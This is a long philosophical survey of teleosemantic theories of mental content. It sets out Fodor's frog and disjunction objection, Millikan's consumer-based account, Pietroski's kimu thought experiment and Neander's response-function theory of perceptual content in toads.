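Fodor supposed, for the sake of argument, that in the frog's surroundings all flies are small dark moving things and all small dark moving things are flies. Snapping at flies and snapping at small dark moving things would then get the frog the same meals, so they were equally adaptive. We can therefore describe the frog's detector as having the function of detecting flies or of detecting small dark moving things, and the history of selection does not favour either description. But a frog that snaps at the pellet makes a mistake only if the function is to detect flies. If the content depends on which description we choose, biology has not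 explained it.

A sentence about what a frog swallowed stays true if we replace "fly" with any other term that applies to the same things, but a sentence about what someone believes may not survive such a replacement. A person can believe that the evening star is bright without believing that Venus is, although the evening star is Venus. According to Lawrence Shapiro's *Darwin and Disjunction* (1992), Fodor claims that statements about what selection favoured, like those about swallowing, stay true when terms are replaced in this way. If so, they are too coarse to settle what a state represents.

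Shapiro replies that a representational state counts as solving a problem of selection only under particular descriptions. Without those descriptions, he argues, biologists could not state the generalisations of foraging theory, which deals with how animals search for food. An ancestral frog had the problem of getting enough to eat, and getting small dark things was part of that problem only insofar as they were edible.

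Millikan gave a similar answer in "Speaking up for Darwin" (1991), where she held that the signal means *food* and neither of Fodor's alternatives. Two properties that always occur together can still explain different things, as a heart's pumping and its noise do. What the frog's ancestors swallowed nourished them because it was food, and its dark colour contributed nothing once it was in the stomach. The signal does not mean *fly* either, because a small beetle would have nourished them just as well.

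The comparison with hearts is imperfect, however. The heart's noise did nothing for survival, whereas being small, dark and moving contributed to the frog's survival by making its visual system respond. Ancestral detectors responded to small dark moving things, which helped frogs to catch them. Eating them nourished the frogs and so helped them to survive and breed. Selection favoured the detector for this whole sequence.

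Neander made the same point in 1995 with an imagined population of antelopes. A change in their haemoglobin increased their uptake of oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where they found richer pasture and became healthier. Each of these effects is a correct answer to the question of what the change was selected for. This difficulty remains even if, contrary to Fodor's unrealistic assumption, some small dark moving things are inedible.

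Millikan can answer Fodor because she holds that content depends on what the consumer needed, which gives her a reason to select one part of the sequence. Neander can also answer him, but she reaches the opposite result because she looks at the producer, which was sensitive to visible features and not to nutrition. Fodor's argument therefore works against a theory that refers only to "the function of the detector". It does not refute a theory that specifies which system's function matters, though Millikan and Neander still have to justify their choices.

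Looking at the consumer may still not narrow the content down to one property. Artiga agrees that Millikan's theory excludes the light on the retina, but thinks that too many properties of the prey remain. In his example, a dragonfly's past catches of mosquitoes succeeded because the mosquitoes were nutritious, but also because they were small enough, close enough and not poisonous. Any of these properties could appear in a good causal explanation of the mechanism's success. In the frog's case, Millikan's theory easily excludes darkness, but smallness is harder to exclude because a frog cannot swallow an insect larger than its mouth.

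Fodor sometimes proposed a different kind of rival content, *fly or pellet*. Artiga treats this as a separate and less serious worry, because pellets played no part in the evolution of the detector and adding them is as arbitrary as adding flying pigs. Excluding such artificial combinations is a general philosophical problem that a theory of content can't fairly be expected to solve.

### Oxygen, gravity and bee-eaters

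The frog's ancestors needed food at the end of the tongue, but they also needed oxygen to breathe and roughly normal gravity for their tongues to hit their targets. If a signal's content includes everything that past successes depended on, the frog's signal should mean something like *there is food here, the air is more than 18 per cent oxygen, and gravity is close to g*, which nobody wants to attribute to a frog.

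Nicholas Shea in 2005 and Karl Bergman in 2021 replied that only conditions specific to the signal count. The frog has and needs oxygen and gravity whether or not it is signalling. Food within reach is specific to the signal, because a frog that is not signalling usually has none in front of it and does not need any there to keep its tongue in its mouth.

Another reply uses what Millikan calls the *least detailed* Normal explanation. A complete explanation of how frogs fed themselves would include gravity, but a shorter one can assume it and mention only what was especially relevant to the consumer's success. Artiga accepts that this removes gravity from the content, but he doubts that it can be used to choose between properties of the prey.

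Millikan's own answer is that only conditions that the producer maps and the consumer exploits can be part of the content. The direction of a bee dance varies with the direction of the nectar, and the bees that follow the dance use this. In her reply to Peacocke, she lists other conditions that a dance needs if it is to lead to nectar. The weather must be moderate, the air must be clean enough, the sun must not be in eclipse, and no bee-eater or bee trap may lie in the way. Dances do not vary systematically with any of these conditions, and the bees do not use a dance as a guide to them.

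Each of these replies seems adequate for oxygen and gravity. A harder case is a condition that, like food, is usually absent when the frog is not signalling.

### Infected flies and nearby crows

A frog that swallows an infected fly may die, and a frog that snaps while a crow is nearby may be eaten. Richard Hall raised this kind of case in 1990, and Neander used it against Millikan in 1995. The meals that helped ancestral frogs survive were uninfected and eaten with no crow nearby. Neander argued that, by Millikan's reasoning, the signal should therefore mean *uninfected food here, with no crow nearby*, and should also exclude every other disaster that could follow a snap.

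Shea and Bergman's reply excludes the crow along with oxygen, because there is usually no crow nearby when the frog is not signalling, and the frog is better off without one at any time. The reply does not exclude the infection, because uninfected food, like food in general, is usually absent when the frog is not signalling.

Papineau's idea of a specific function offers a solution. In his example, the state that guides a thirsty person to water has done its job once the person drinks, even if a faulty stomach prevents the water from doing any good. One could likewise say that the frog's snapping mechanism has done its job once it has delivered a fly, and that the infection causes trouble later. This excludes both the infection and the crow from what the signal means while considering only the consumer. But it may exclude too much, because the most immediate effect of snapping may be just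 to get a small moving object into the mouth, and then the signal would no longer mean *food*.

Millikan replied differently, in 2004 and again in 2009. She argued that the frog's signal could mean *uninfected food* only if the visual system had the function of producing signals that correspond to uninfected food. It could have that function only if it were sensitive to something close to the frog, such as a pattern of light, that carried the information that the food was uninfected. Millikan says there is no such pattern, and none that carries the information that crows are absent.

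This is more obviously true of infection than of crows, because frogs can see large moving objects such as crows. Finding out whether the signal for prey changes when a crow is in view would require recording from a frog with a fly and a large moving shape in front of it at the same time.

The reply surprised readers who had taken Millikan to hold that the consumer alone determines content. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that many passages in her early work, especially in "Biosemantics", suggest this reading, but that she rejects it. In her 1995 reply to Peacocke, she says that she had "suppressed" the producer's role in "Biosemantics", where her main task was to distinguish her theory from causal ones, and that this role was plain in chapter 6 of her 1984 book. She argues for the producer's role on the grounds that functions are things that ancestral mechanisms actually did. Producers can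 therefore have the function of making signals that correspond to some condition only if their ancestors had an effective way of making such signals, at least in some circumstances.

Millikan had stated the requirement clearly by 1995, and it follows from a definition of function she had held all along, so she did not invent it to save the theory from infected flies. But it does change the theory most readers took from "Biosemantics". The derivation of *food* above starts from what the consumer needed, and the producer only sends the signal. In the reply about infected flies, the consumer's needs would allow a more specific content, but the producer's limits rule it out.

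Millikan requires only a systematic correspondence, which is still weaker than a causal requirement. Withrington, who adds a condition on production to a theory based on benefits, requires that what a signal represents be among the causes of the signalling. When Shea proposed that simple representations must also carry correlational information, Millikan replied in 2007 that an account of why true representations lead to successful behaviour need not mention natural information.

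It is hard to say how sensitive the producer has to be. Suppose sensitivity to a property means that the signal would change if that property changed and everything visible stayed the same. The frog's visual system is then insensitive to infection, as Millikan wants, but also to whether something is food, because it responds to a pellet that looks like a fly just as it does to a fly.

Suppose instead that a reliable correlation in the frog's surroundings is enough. In a pond where 90 of every 100 small dark moving things are food and 85 are uninfected food, the frog's signal is good evidence of food, but almost as good evidence of uninfected food. Millikan's later notion of natural information, on which a sign need only be reliable within a limited area, does not obviously help, because in an area where small dark things are usually flies, they may also usually be healthy flies.

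Millikan therefore needs a standard of sensitivity that *food* meets and *uninfected food* does not, but neither of these standards separates the two. If she adopted the strict standard, her theory would come close to Neander's. Manolo Martínez also challenged her reply in 2013.

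## The case against food as the content, 1992 to 2012

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski described imaginary creatures that, if Millikan is right, represent something they could never recognise. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the kimu are simple-minded, colour-blind creatures. A mutation then gives one of them, Jack, an internal mechanism that produces a brain state, B, in response to red light. Jack and the descendants who inherit the mutation enjoy B, so they seek out red things and climb the nearest hill every morning to see the sun rise.

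Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn. Kimu that have climbed the hill escape them, and this is the only reason the mutation spreads. The climbers don't know this, may never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of them.

Pietroski describes B as representing red, and the kimu as wanting to see red. Millikan's theory gives a different answer, by the same steps that gave *food* for the frog. The mechanism that uses B sends the kimu uphill, and selection preserved it because it kept kimu away from snorf. It did so on mornings when there were fewer snorf in the direction B sent them, and the redness of the sky did not itself protect them. So on her theory B means something like *fewer snorf this way*, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red.

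Pietroski proposed behavioural tests to show how implausible this is. The kimu will join a crowd of snorf if someone plants a red flag in it, and they will follow a snorf that someone has painted red.

These tests settle less than they seem to, because Millikan would expect the same behaviour. On her theory, a kimu that walks up to the flag has made a mistake, like a toad that snaps at cardboard, though the kimu's mistake is fatal. The tests show what the kimu can discriminate, which nobody disputes. The story is persuasive because it is odd to say that an animal represents where the snorf are when it would not react to a snorf at close range.

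Rountree (1997), in *The Plausibility of Teleological Content Ascriptions*, denied that the story supports this reaction. He argued that the intuitions Pietroski relies on require fairly sophisticated creatures, whereas the kimu are comparable to real organisms for which those intuitions do not arise. Making the kimu more sophisticated would not help, because the scenario would then be unlikely to arise through evolution and our intuitions about it would be unreliable. This is a reasonable worry about imaginary animals, but if intuitions about simple creatures are weak evidence, so is the intuition that a toad must be wrong about cardboard, which has done much to make *food* attractive as the content.

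### Millikan's tortoise

Millikan, in *On Clear and Confused Ideas* (2000), accepted that the kimu represent the direction with fewer snorf, and tried to make this easier to believe. She first set aside what B feels like, because the feel of a state is a poor guide to what it represents. Bats perceive shapes by ear, and for all anyone knows, a square sounds to them as a chord sounds to us. A kimu also doesn't interpret B as a person would interpret a snorf's footprint, since that would require another way of thinking about snorf, which it lacks. The only question left is whether a state that steers the kimu toward red light could represent the direction with fewer snorf.

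Millikan's main argument is a comparison with certain tortoises that are attracted to green things. In the desert they will head for any patch of green on the horizon, because green tends to go with edible plants. The plants' nutritious properties accompany the green light but do not produce it. If green cannot mean "chow over there" to the tortoise, she asks, what could mean this to anyone? Human food does not appear as such in any causal law either, so people who see that dinner is on the table also rely on a correlation between how things look and whether they are good to eat.

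The tortoise is a more persuasive case than the kimu, and one difference between them may matter. The thing that looks green to the tortoise is the thing that will feed it, just as the worm-shaped thing in front of a toad is usually what it ends up eating. The rising sun is connected with the absence of snorf only because the two lie in the same direction at the same time of day. Someone could therefore accept that tortoises and toads represent *food* but deny that the kimu represents *fewer snorf*. Millikan cannot easily do so, because her derivation treats all these cases alike.

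She also rejects the broader assumption that a creature can represent only what it can tell apart from everything else. She grew up among grey squirrels and can think about them, even if she can't tell them from Australian tree possums. If someone released possums in her neighbourhood, her thoughts would still be about squirrels. She calls the opposing view a form of verificationism because it limits what an organism can represent to what it could conclusively verify when in good health.

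In her 2007 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on teleological theories, Neander replied that human thoughts of this kind may be a special achievement. Many philosophers and psychologists think that a concept such as *water* involves an implicit intention to refer to whatever hidden nature explains the familiar surface properties. Children can probably form such intentions from an early age, but toads and tortoises presumably never can. If so, the squirrel example shows that people can represent what they cannot discriminate, but leaves open whether a tortoise can.

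Millikan's answer also shows how sensitive she thinks a producer has to be. She requires a correlation that persists for a good reason, but it can be far from perfect. A small shadow moving over the ground can be a natural sign of a flying predator even if many such shadows have other causes. By this standard, the red sky is a sign of safety and green is a sign of food. But this is the weaker of the two standards she might have used against the infected flies, and it does not exclude *uninfected food* as the content.

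### Price on why the kimu climb

Carolyn Price, whose theory of content resembles Millikan's, defended the same reading of the kimu in 2001 for another reason. She holds that we attribute content to a creature to make its behaviour look rational, a view she shares with Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett. Wanting to avoid predators is a better reason for climbing a hill every morning than wanting to look at something red, so the attribution that mentions snorf explains the climb better.

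One can reply that people often climb hills for the view, and nobody finds them irrational. The red flag is a harder case for Price. On her reading, a kimu that joins the snorf around the flag has mistaken a place full of snorf for a place without them, and it will repeat the mistake whenever something red is near a snorf. If the kimu simply likes red, we can explain its behaviour without attributing these errors to it. Price's attribution makes more sense of the climb, but Pietroski's makes more sense of the response to the flag, so the aim of making behaviour rational does not clearly favour either.

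The reason Price gives for the climbing, avoiding snorf, may also not be the individual kimu's reason. It explains why the habit spread among the kimu, but it less clearly explains why a particular kimu climbs on a particular morning, since the animal would set off even if every snorf had died overnight. Pietroski's underlying complaint about Millikan was that she conflates these two kinds of explanation.

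### The antelope's haemoglobin

The history of selection does not settle the matter. The mutation spread because it saved kimu from snorf, but it did so by making them respond to red, and selection favoured it for that too. Neander's antelopes are in the same position. Their altered haemoglobin gave them more oxygen, which let them move to higher ground, where the pasture was richer. Selection favoured the trait for this whole chain of effects, so it does not single out any one of them as the trait's function.

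Neander argues that appealing to consumers only moves the problem, because their functions form a chain too. The frog's digestive system has the function of nourishing the frog, but also of performing certain chemical operations on whatever the frog swallows. The tongue mechanism has the function of catching food, but also of snapping when and where the brain directs it. Millikan has to rely instead on her idea of a Normal condition, and on the intuition that when a snap benefited a frog, what really mattered was having something nutritious at the end of the tongue.

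In 1995, Neander chose among a trait's functions by asking when the trait malfunctions. Suppose a new highway cuts the antelopes off from the high pasture. The trait no longer gets them there, but there is nothing wrong with their blood. The trait malfunctions only if it cannot alter the haemoglobin. Altering the haemoglobin is its most immediate function, and it performs all its other functions by doing so. Neander proposed that in simple systems the most immediate function also determines content. The frog's visual system helps to feed the frog by detecting small, dark, moving things, so on this view its state represents small, dark, moving things.

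Millikan objected that a thing can have a function it needs help to perform. The can opener on her kitchen wall cannot open a can until she picks one up, but it is not broken, and its function is still to open cans. Similarly, a healthy visual system may have the function of signalling food even though it succeeds only where small moving things are edible.

She took Neander to be denying that anything has functions of this more remote kind. But in the encyclopedia, Neander says that the antelope's trait has every function in the chain and that one of them has a privileged role. The can opener example does not refute this position, but it does raise the question of why the test for malfunction should also be the test for content. Neander's 1995 proposal looks weak on this point. A malfunction is a fault in the animal, but it seems that healthy animals in unlucky surroundings can also be wrong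 about things. If so, a representation can fail even when nothing in the animal has malfunctioned.

The proposal also appears to prove too much, because a frog detects a small dark object by responding to the light the object reflects, and responding to light is an even more immediate function. Millikan concluded that on Neander's view all representation would be of such nearby stimuli, and no frog would represent anything out in the pond. The antelope example strongly supports the claim that selection for a trait does not pick out a single link in the chain, but it does not show that the right link is the one nearest the animal. Neander later looked for a different reason to choose visible features.

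### What vision science needs from content

Neander found this reason in the practice of science. Price had assumed that we attribute content to make behaviour rational. Neander replied in "Content for Cognitive Science", a chapter in Graham Macdonald and Papineau's collection *Teleosemantics* (2006), that this may be so in everyday life, but that cognitive scientists attribute content to explain how an animal's capacities work. If teleosemantics is to support that science, it should provide contents that the science can use.

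An account of the toad's visual system has to explain how the toad sorts moving objects into those it hunts, those it avoids and those it leaves alone. The usual kind of explanation divides this process into stages at which the brain extracts information from the pattern of light on the retina and passes on the result. According to a standard principle of vision science, the visual system first represents surface features such as size, shape and motion. It can represent deeper properties, such as being nutritious, only later, because it has to infer them from the surface features.

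Millikan's theory seems to break this rule. In the simple cases that philosophers discuss, it holds that the animal's perceptual state represents only a deep property, so the toad would represent food without representing how the thing it takes to be food looks. Neander argued that such a content cannot help explain the processing. The toad's brain states carry no information about prey as such, and she thinks they represent that a certain configuration of visible features, either a small bug-like shape or a longer worm-like one, is present in the cell's receptive field.

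Ewert's worm-like strip and antiworm are the same piece of cardboard, so the T5(2) cells cannot be responding to a difference in food value. On Millikan's theory, it would be true that the toad takes the first for food and not the second, but saying so restates what anyone watching the toad already knows. To explain the difference, a physiologist has to mention the strip's orientation relative to its direction of movement.

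This argument has a gap, however. The principle that the visual system represents surface features first allows it to represent deeper properties later, and the T5(2) cells are a late stage. Millikan could accept that the retinal and thalamic cells represent edges and extents, and hold that the T5(2) cells, whose axons run on to the motor regions, are the first to represent *food*. Neander therefore has to show that the T5(2) cells belong to the stage that represents surface features.

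The physiology gives Neander's view some support. The T5(2) cells roughly subtract one of the earlier cells' measures of shape from another, and the result still seems to concern shape. No information about edibility enters the circuit at that point. One might object that, for an animal as simple as a toad, inferring that something is food just is passing a signal about its shape to the feeding mechanism. Whether a change of use alone can turn a signal about shape into a signal about food is very close to Neander and Millikan's original disagreement, so Neander's appeal to vision science cannot settle it without further argument. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of the collection also says that Neander does not address Millikan's arguments at every point where she might.

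### Schulte's test

Peter Schulte reached a similar conclusion in a 2012 paper about frogs. He observed that philosophers often choose between theories of content by consulting their intuitions about what a frog represents, and he thought this method dubious. He proposed testing theories empirically instead, by asking whether the content they attribute to an animal fits our best scientific explanations of the animal's behaviour.

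Schulte found that Millikan's theory fails the test because it omits properties that the content should include (being small, dark and moving) and includes one that it should not (being frog food).

The evidence for the first of these findings is better. Nobody can explain why a frog snaps at a pellet, or why it starves among motionless insects, without mentioning size and movement. So if the frog's state has any content that helps to explain this behaviour, that content probably includes visible features. The second finding also depends on the premise that *food* would add nothing to the explanation. This is plausible for a single snap, which would have happened in the same way if the fly had been a pellet. It is less obvious for patterns of behaviour that extend over days, such as an animal's staying where the hunting is good.

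The test is valuable because it gives both sides something to look up, but its result depends on which explanations we count as the best and on what we want them to explain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Schulte and Neander both measure Millikan's theory against mainstream theories of perception. These theories explain behaviour by tracing how an animal processes information, but biologists also explain it in other ways.

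### Why the toad snaps and why snapping works

A defender of *food* as the content can therefore accept Neander's account of how toads see, on the grounds that the account and the content explain different things. Suppose a toad snaps first at a worm and then at a shred of bark that the wind is pushing along lengthwise. Their visible features explain why the toad snapped at both. But since the worm and the bark looked alike, we have to mention that the worm was food to explain why only the first snap got the toad a meal.

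Use-based theories are meant to provide this kind of explanation. Papineau equates a signal's truth condition with the circumstance in which the response to it would help the animal survive. On this view, the toad's signal was true of the worm and false of the bark, which explains why the first snap got the toad food and the second did not. On Neander's account, the toad represented both objects correctly, and a toad with only cardboard to hunt would keep representing its surroundings correctly even as it starved.

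In the 2007 encyclopedia article, Neander allowed that contents suited to the study of information processing may not suit every other approach. She mentioned foraging theory, on which Shapiro had based his reply to Fodor, and the tradition of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied perception in terms of what an animal's surroundings allow it to do.

Ganson (2026), in *The dual role of sensory systems*, develops the reply using sensory ecology, a branch of biology that studies what information organisms need and how they evolved to get it. Ganson's example is the hearing of moths that bats hunt. High-frequency sound shaped the moth's ear, while the threat from bats shaped the escape flight it triggers. Ganson agrees with Neander that mainstream cognitive science favours the view that the system represents the sound. But the moth needs to know about bats, and Ganson argues that basic sensory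 systems also carry information about *affordances* (here, resources and threats).

This seems right as a claim about information, but it does not yet establish *food* or *bat* as a content, because a state can carry information about things it does not represent. The firing of a toad's T5(2) cells depends partly on the season and so carries some information about the time of year, but nobody thinks it represents the season.

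The appeal to success has a similar weakness. We can explain the toad's meal by saying that its visual system picked out something worm-shaped, that most worm-shaped things in the garden are edible, and that this one was. This explanation includes food only as a fact about the garden, and does not require the toad to represent it. Similarly, we can explain the survival of the kimu by saying that they are on the hill while the snorf hunt in the valley, without supposing that the kimu represent snorf. To infer content from an explanation of success, Millikan must also claim that the purpose of content is to explain success. Her theory assumes this, but people who study vision have little reason to accept it.

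If both contents are legitimate, the toad that snaps at cardboard is right about the shape and wrong about the food, and there is no further fact about whether it was simply mistaken. That need not revive Fodor's worry that content depends on how we choose to describe things, as long as facts about the producer fix one content and facts about the consumer fix the other. In her article, Neander already allows a single state to have both a perceptual content, based on what perceptual processing connects it with, and a motor content, based on what it makes the muscles do. But the motor content of the toad's state would be something like *snap there*, and a toad that snaps at the right place carries out that instruction correctly whether it hits a worm or a strip of cardboard.

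## Neander's theory that perception represents visible features, 2013 to 2017

Neander's appeal to vision science gave her a reason to say that the toad's state represents visible features. She still needed a theory on which the state represents those features but not the light they reflect. Millikan had complained that the 1995 proposal did not exclude the light. Neander offered a new theory in "Toward an Informational Teleosemantics", her chapter of *Millikan and Her Critics* (2013), and developed it in her book *A Mark of the Mental* (2017).

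The theory covers only the states of sensory and perceptual systems, not thoughts or beliefs. Neander takes from Dretske the idea that these states have the function of carrying information, but her notion of information is simpler than his. In her account, an event carries information about whatever caused it. The signal does not have to guarantee anything, so Neander does not need Dretske's channel conditions.

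### Response functions

Millikan and Papineau had rejected this approach because they held that functions are effects. Pumping is an effect of the heart, but whatever causes a toad's signal is not an effect of that signal. Millikan argued in 1989 that having a certain cause cannot be the function of a state, and Papineau complained in 1998 that Neander had started "at the wrong end" by asking what a state is supposed to detect.

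Neander replied that a system can have the function of doing one thing in response to another, which she calls a *response function*. She uses "response" in a purely causal sense. A visual system responds to red by going into a certain state if an instance of red causes it to go into that state.

Neander gives the everyday example of waiting for friends to phone about dinner. You can pick up the phone at random moments, or only when it rings. If you pick it up at random, you waste time and your friends may not get through. You lift the receiver either way, so the second policy is better only because of what prompts you to lift it.

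The pineal gland secretes melatonin, which makes people sleepy, when the light dims. Neander imagines two rival mechanisms, one that secretes melatonin when the light brightens and one that secretes it more or less at random. All three produce the same hormone, but secreting it when the light dims is probably the most useful for a creature with poor night vision. Selection could therefore favour the pineal gland because of what triggers it, and its function would be to secrete melatonin in response to dimming light.

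Shea had argued in 2007 that how an effect comes about makes no difference to evolution, so even an effect produced at random can be a function if it contributed systematically to survival. Neander partly agrees, accepting that selection could not have favored the actual gland over one that worked at random if both had served their owners equally well. But it is safe to assume that the random one would have served them less well. Likewise, a toad whose T5(2) cells fired at random might snap as often as any other toad, but it would seldom catch anything.

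She also argues that the usual definitions of selected function already allow for response functions. Her own 1991 definition appeals to what earlier items of the same type *did*, and responding is something a system can do. She explains that she meant the title of that paper, *Functions as Selected Effects*, to stress "selected" and not "effects", though it may seem to exclude response functions.

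This defence of response functions is convincing, but Millikan may already have accepted them. In *A Mark of the Mental*, a review with the same title as Neander's book, Martinez points out that Millikan described such functions in 1984, calling them relational proper functions. Her first example was the device in a chameleon that has the function of matching the animal's skin to whatever it is sitting on. Artiga makes a similar point in a review of *Millikan and Her Critics*, and Neander concedes it in a footnote in her book.

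Martinez is more doubtful of the further claim that representations themselves have the function of carrying information. The pineal gland may have the function of secreting melatonin at night, but the melatonin's function is to cause sleepiness, not to carry information about the time. However, when Neander says that a state has the function of carrying information about red, she means only that the system has the function of producing that state in response to red. Both theories therefore allow for response functions, and the dispute is about whether these functions determine content.

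### From a millipede to a T5(2) cell

Neander's analysis has two clauses. Let R be a type of perceptual state, S the system that produces it, C a candidate for its content, and Q some cause of R that is nearer to the animal than C. Then R represents C, and not Q, if:

1. selection favoured S for producing R in response to C; and
2. if selection also favoured S for producing R in response to Q, it did so because responding to Q was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

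In the book she adds to the first clause that S must respond to things that are C *in virtue of* their being C.

Suppose that a millipede crosses a toad's field of view. The causal chain runs as follows:

1. A small elongated object moves in the direction of its long axis.
2. The object reflects light in a changing pattern.
3. The light forms a moving image on the toad's retina.
4. Retinal cells fire and send signals along the optic nerve.
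5. After further processing in the midbrain, T5(2) cells fire.

The first clause excludes *food*, for reasons explained below, but it does not single out one link in this chain. Toads can respond to a moving object only by responding to the light, the retinal image and the activity in the optic nerve, so if selection favoured the first response, it favoured the others too. The second clause relies on an asymmetry between these responses. Ancestral toads benefited from responding to light because this was how they responded to objects in front of them, and not the other way round.

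| Candidate content | Did selection favour the system for responding to it? | Was this a means of responding to something further away? |
|---|---|---|
| Food | No | Does not arise |
| Small elongated object moving lengthwise | Yes | No |
| Pattern of light from the object | Yes | Yes |
| Moving image on the retina | Yes | Yes |
| Activity in the optic nerve | Yes | Yes |

Only the moving object has a "yes" followed by a "no", so on Neander's theory the firing represents the moving object. This answers Millikan's complaint that the firing would represent whatever stimulus is nearest the animal.

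The firing also has to represent where the object is. Each T5(2) cell responds to things in its own receptive field, and Neander takes that region to be part of the content. Dretske suggested in 1988 that a state represents whichever condition is most probable when the state occurs. Egan reports, in *The elusive role of normal-proper function in cognitive science*, that Neander rejects this because it would make the location too vague. If a cell's firing makes it 90 per cent probable that something worm-like is in the cell's receptive field, the probability that something worm-like is in some larger region around it must be at least as high. The most probable condition would therefore locate the object only vaguely, although the toad can aim much more precisely.

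### What ancestral toads could not detect

The first row of the table depends on Neander's central argument that selection cannot favour a system for a sensitivity it never had. The visual systems of ancestral toads were not sensitive to nutritional value, so T5(2) firing does not represent food.

Neander treats the food value of prey as a background fact about the toad's evolution, like the fact that most prey were free of disease. This also solves the problem that infected flies posed for Millikan. Ancestral visual systems could detect neither nutrition nor infection, so Neander excludes both from the content and does not need a standard of sensitivity that includes one but not the other.

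T5(2) cells respond even to distasteful earthworms. If some ancestral toads had had cells that did not respond to them, and had left more offspring as a result, selection could have favoured those cells for distinguishing distasteful worms from others. The content would then have been more specific, because the toads would have discriminated more finely.

Neander can answer Fodor that being a fly and being a small dark moving thing differ in what they cause, even if the two always occur together. A frog's visual system responds to a fly because it is small, dark and moving, and its being a fly makes no further difference. She gives the same answer for green and *grue*, which have also always occurred together so far. Philosophers define *grue* as the property of being green and observed before a certain date, say 2040, or else being blue, so everything green that anyone has seen has also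 been grue. But as Martinez reports, Neander holds that a system responds to grue as such only if it is ready to change its pattern of response in 2040, and a visual system that can't track the date isn't ready to do that.

The argument about nutrition is hard to fault, but Millikan could agree that selection never favoured the toad's visual system for responding to nutritional value and still hold that the signal means *food*, because the snapping mechanism needed food. Neander therefore needs the further premise that a perceptual state represents what its producer has the function of responding to. She supports it mainly by arguing, at length in the book, that such contents suit the explanations of vision science. Egan doubts that selected functions contribute to those explanations, but she thinks the book's chapter on toads should end the dispute among teleosemanticists over the content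 of the toad's signal.

### Cardboard, damaged brains and illusions

On Neander's theory, a toad that snaps at a strip moving lengthwise makes no perceptual error. Some early writers on teleosemantics thought this kind of result refuted a theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they assumed that the frog's signal had to mean *food* or *fly*, because otherwise the frog could never misrepresent anything.

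That assumption was mistaken. When a toad with pretectal damage turns toward a strip moving broadside, the firing of its T5(2) cells is false, because its visual system still has the function of producing this firing in response to things moving lengthwise.

Healthy animals can also misperceive. A grey patch surrounded by green can look reddish to a person with healthy eyes and a healthy brain. The state that represents red then occurs with no red in front of the person, so it is false on Neander's theory. This improves on her 1995 proposal, which had trouble accounting for errors by undamaged animals.

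The theory can consistently treat the grey patch and the cardboard differently, even though undamaged visual systems respond to both and neither benefited the animal's ancestors. Selection favoured the toad's response to things that are elongated and moving lengthwise, and the cardboard has that property, as did a twig blown lengthwise past an ancestral toad. The grey patch lacks the property for which selection favoured the response to it, because it is not red.

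Neander's theory excludes *reliable misrepresentation*, in which a healthy system always represents one thing when something else is there. Mendelovici and Bourget describe this kind of error in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental* and think colour experience may be an example. Surfaces cause colour experience by reflecting light in certain proportions, but the experience arguably presents colours as simple properties that no surface has. On Neander's theory, such experiences represent the surfaces' ways of reflecting light and are usually correct. Mendelovici and Bourget expect that she would deny that reliable misrepresentation is possible. This matters more for conscious experience than for toads, because nobody has suggested that worms aren't really long.

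### Millikan's reply

Millikan replied to Neander's chapter in the same volume. According to Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in the *Introduction*, she concentrated on representations that are true by accident. Suppose someone infers from mistaken evidence that the philosopher Dan Dennett is in the next room, and he happens to be there. Dennett's presence did not cause the belief, so the belief carries no information about his presence. But the belief is true, and the mechanisms that use it will perform their functions just as well as if it had been formed in the usual way. Millikan concluded that selection favours representation producers for making true representations, regardless of how they make them. She added that a theory of content has to explain how a representation can be true despite "accident or malfunction", as well as how it can be false.

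A toad's signal could be true by accident if a T5(2) cell fired by chance just as a beetle walked into its receptive field. The toad would snap and catch the beetle. Neander's theory can count this signal as true, because the signal's content depends on what the system has the function of responding to, and its truth depends only on whether such a thing is there. Accidental truth is therefore not a counterexample to her account of content, but it does threaten her claim that selection favoured the system for producing signals with certain causes.

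Her answer to Shea seems to meet this threat as well. One lucky snap feeds a toad as well as any other, but selection depends on how mechanisms perform over many snaps, and lucky ones are too rare to keep a toad alive. Toads had true signals often enough to benefit from them because worm-like things caused their cells to fire. Millikan is right that the snapping mechanism's success doesn't depend on how a particular signal came about, but how the visual system usually produces its signals could still have affected selection.

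Her other point concerned the theory's scope. Some representations, such as a thought about tomorrow, cannot be caused by what they represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that this does not count against Neander's proposal itself, because such a thought is not a perceptual state.

Because Neander restricts her theory to perception, she still has to explain how most other content derives, as she assumes it ultimately does, from the content of perception and perhaps of a few core concepts. Millikan's theory applies to both perception and thought. In her reply to another chapter, which Ryder and colleagues also summarise, Millikan observes that a sign and what it is about often share a cause, as when dark clouds cause both the belief that it will rain and the rain. If a thought can represent something that did not cause it, Neander needs to explain why a perceptual state cannot. Perception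 plausibly differs from thought in this way, since perceiving something seems to require being affected by it. But that requirement concerns when an animal succeeds in perceiving, and Millikan could accept it without accepting that the causes of a perceptual state fix its content.

### Whether the second clause reaches too far

The second clause moves the content away from the animal, and several critics have asked why it stops at the surface of the prey. Artiga argues in a review of *Millikan and Her Critics* that a toad responds to worm-like shapes by responding to light, but it also responds to worms by responding to worm-like shapes. If the first "by" takes the content from the light to the shape, the second should take it from the shape to the worm, and then the snap at the cardboard is an error after all. Price, reviewing the same volume in *Teleosemantics re-examined* (2014), also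 doubts that the second clause is consistent with the theory's basic idea.

Neander replies in the book that the second clause chooses only between candidates that satisfy the first. The toad's visual system is not sensitive to whether something is a worm, so *worm* fails the first clause and the second never applies to it. Schulte, who has his own criticisms of the theory, agrees that the two clauses are consistent.

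This depends heavily on the words "in virtue of" in the first clause. Martinez objects that the truth of a causal claim often depends on context. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to their visible features, and Lettvin and colleagues presented the frog's fibres as a system for detecting bugs. If that describes the causes correctly, the first clause allows the content *bug*.

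Martinez also asks what happens if Neander defines sensitivity by what the toad can discriminate. She wants the content to match a capacity that a normal toad actually has, and not one that it only approximates. That standard excludes *food*, since toads tell food from other things only roughly. But it may exclude visible features too, because of a result in information theory known as the *data-processing inequality*. If X affects Z only by way of Y, then

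*I*(X; Z) ≤ *I*(Y; Z),

where *I*(X; Z) is the amount of information that Z carries about X in the statistical sense. Let X be the object's visible features, Y the pattern of light and Z the firing of the T5(2) cells. The firing then carries at least as much information about the light as about the features. So if content had to go to whatever the cells track best, *shape* could never beat *light*.

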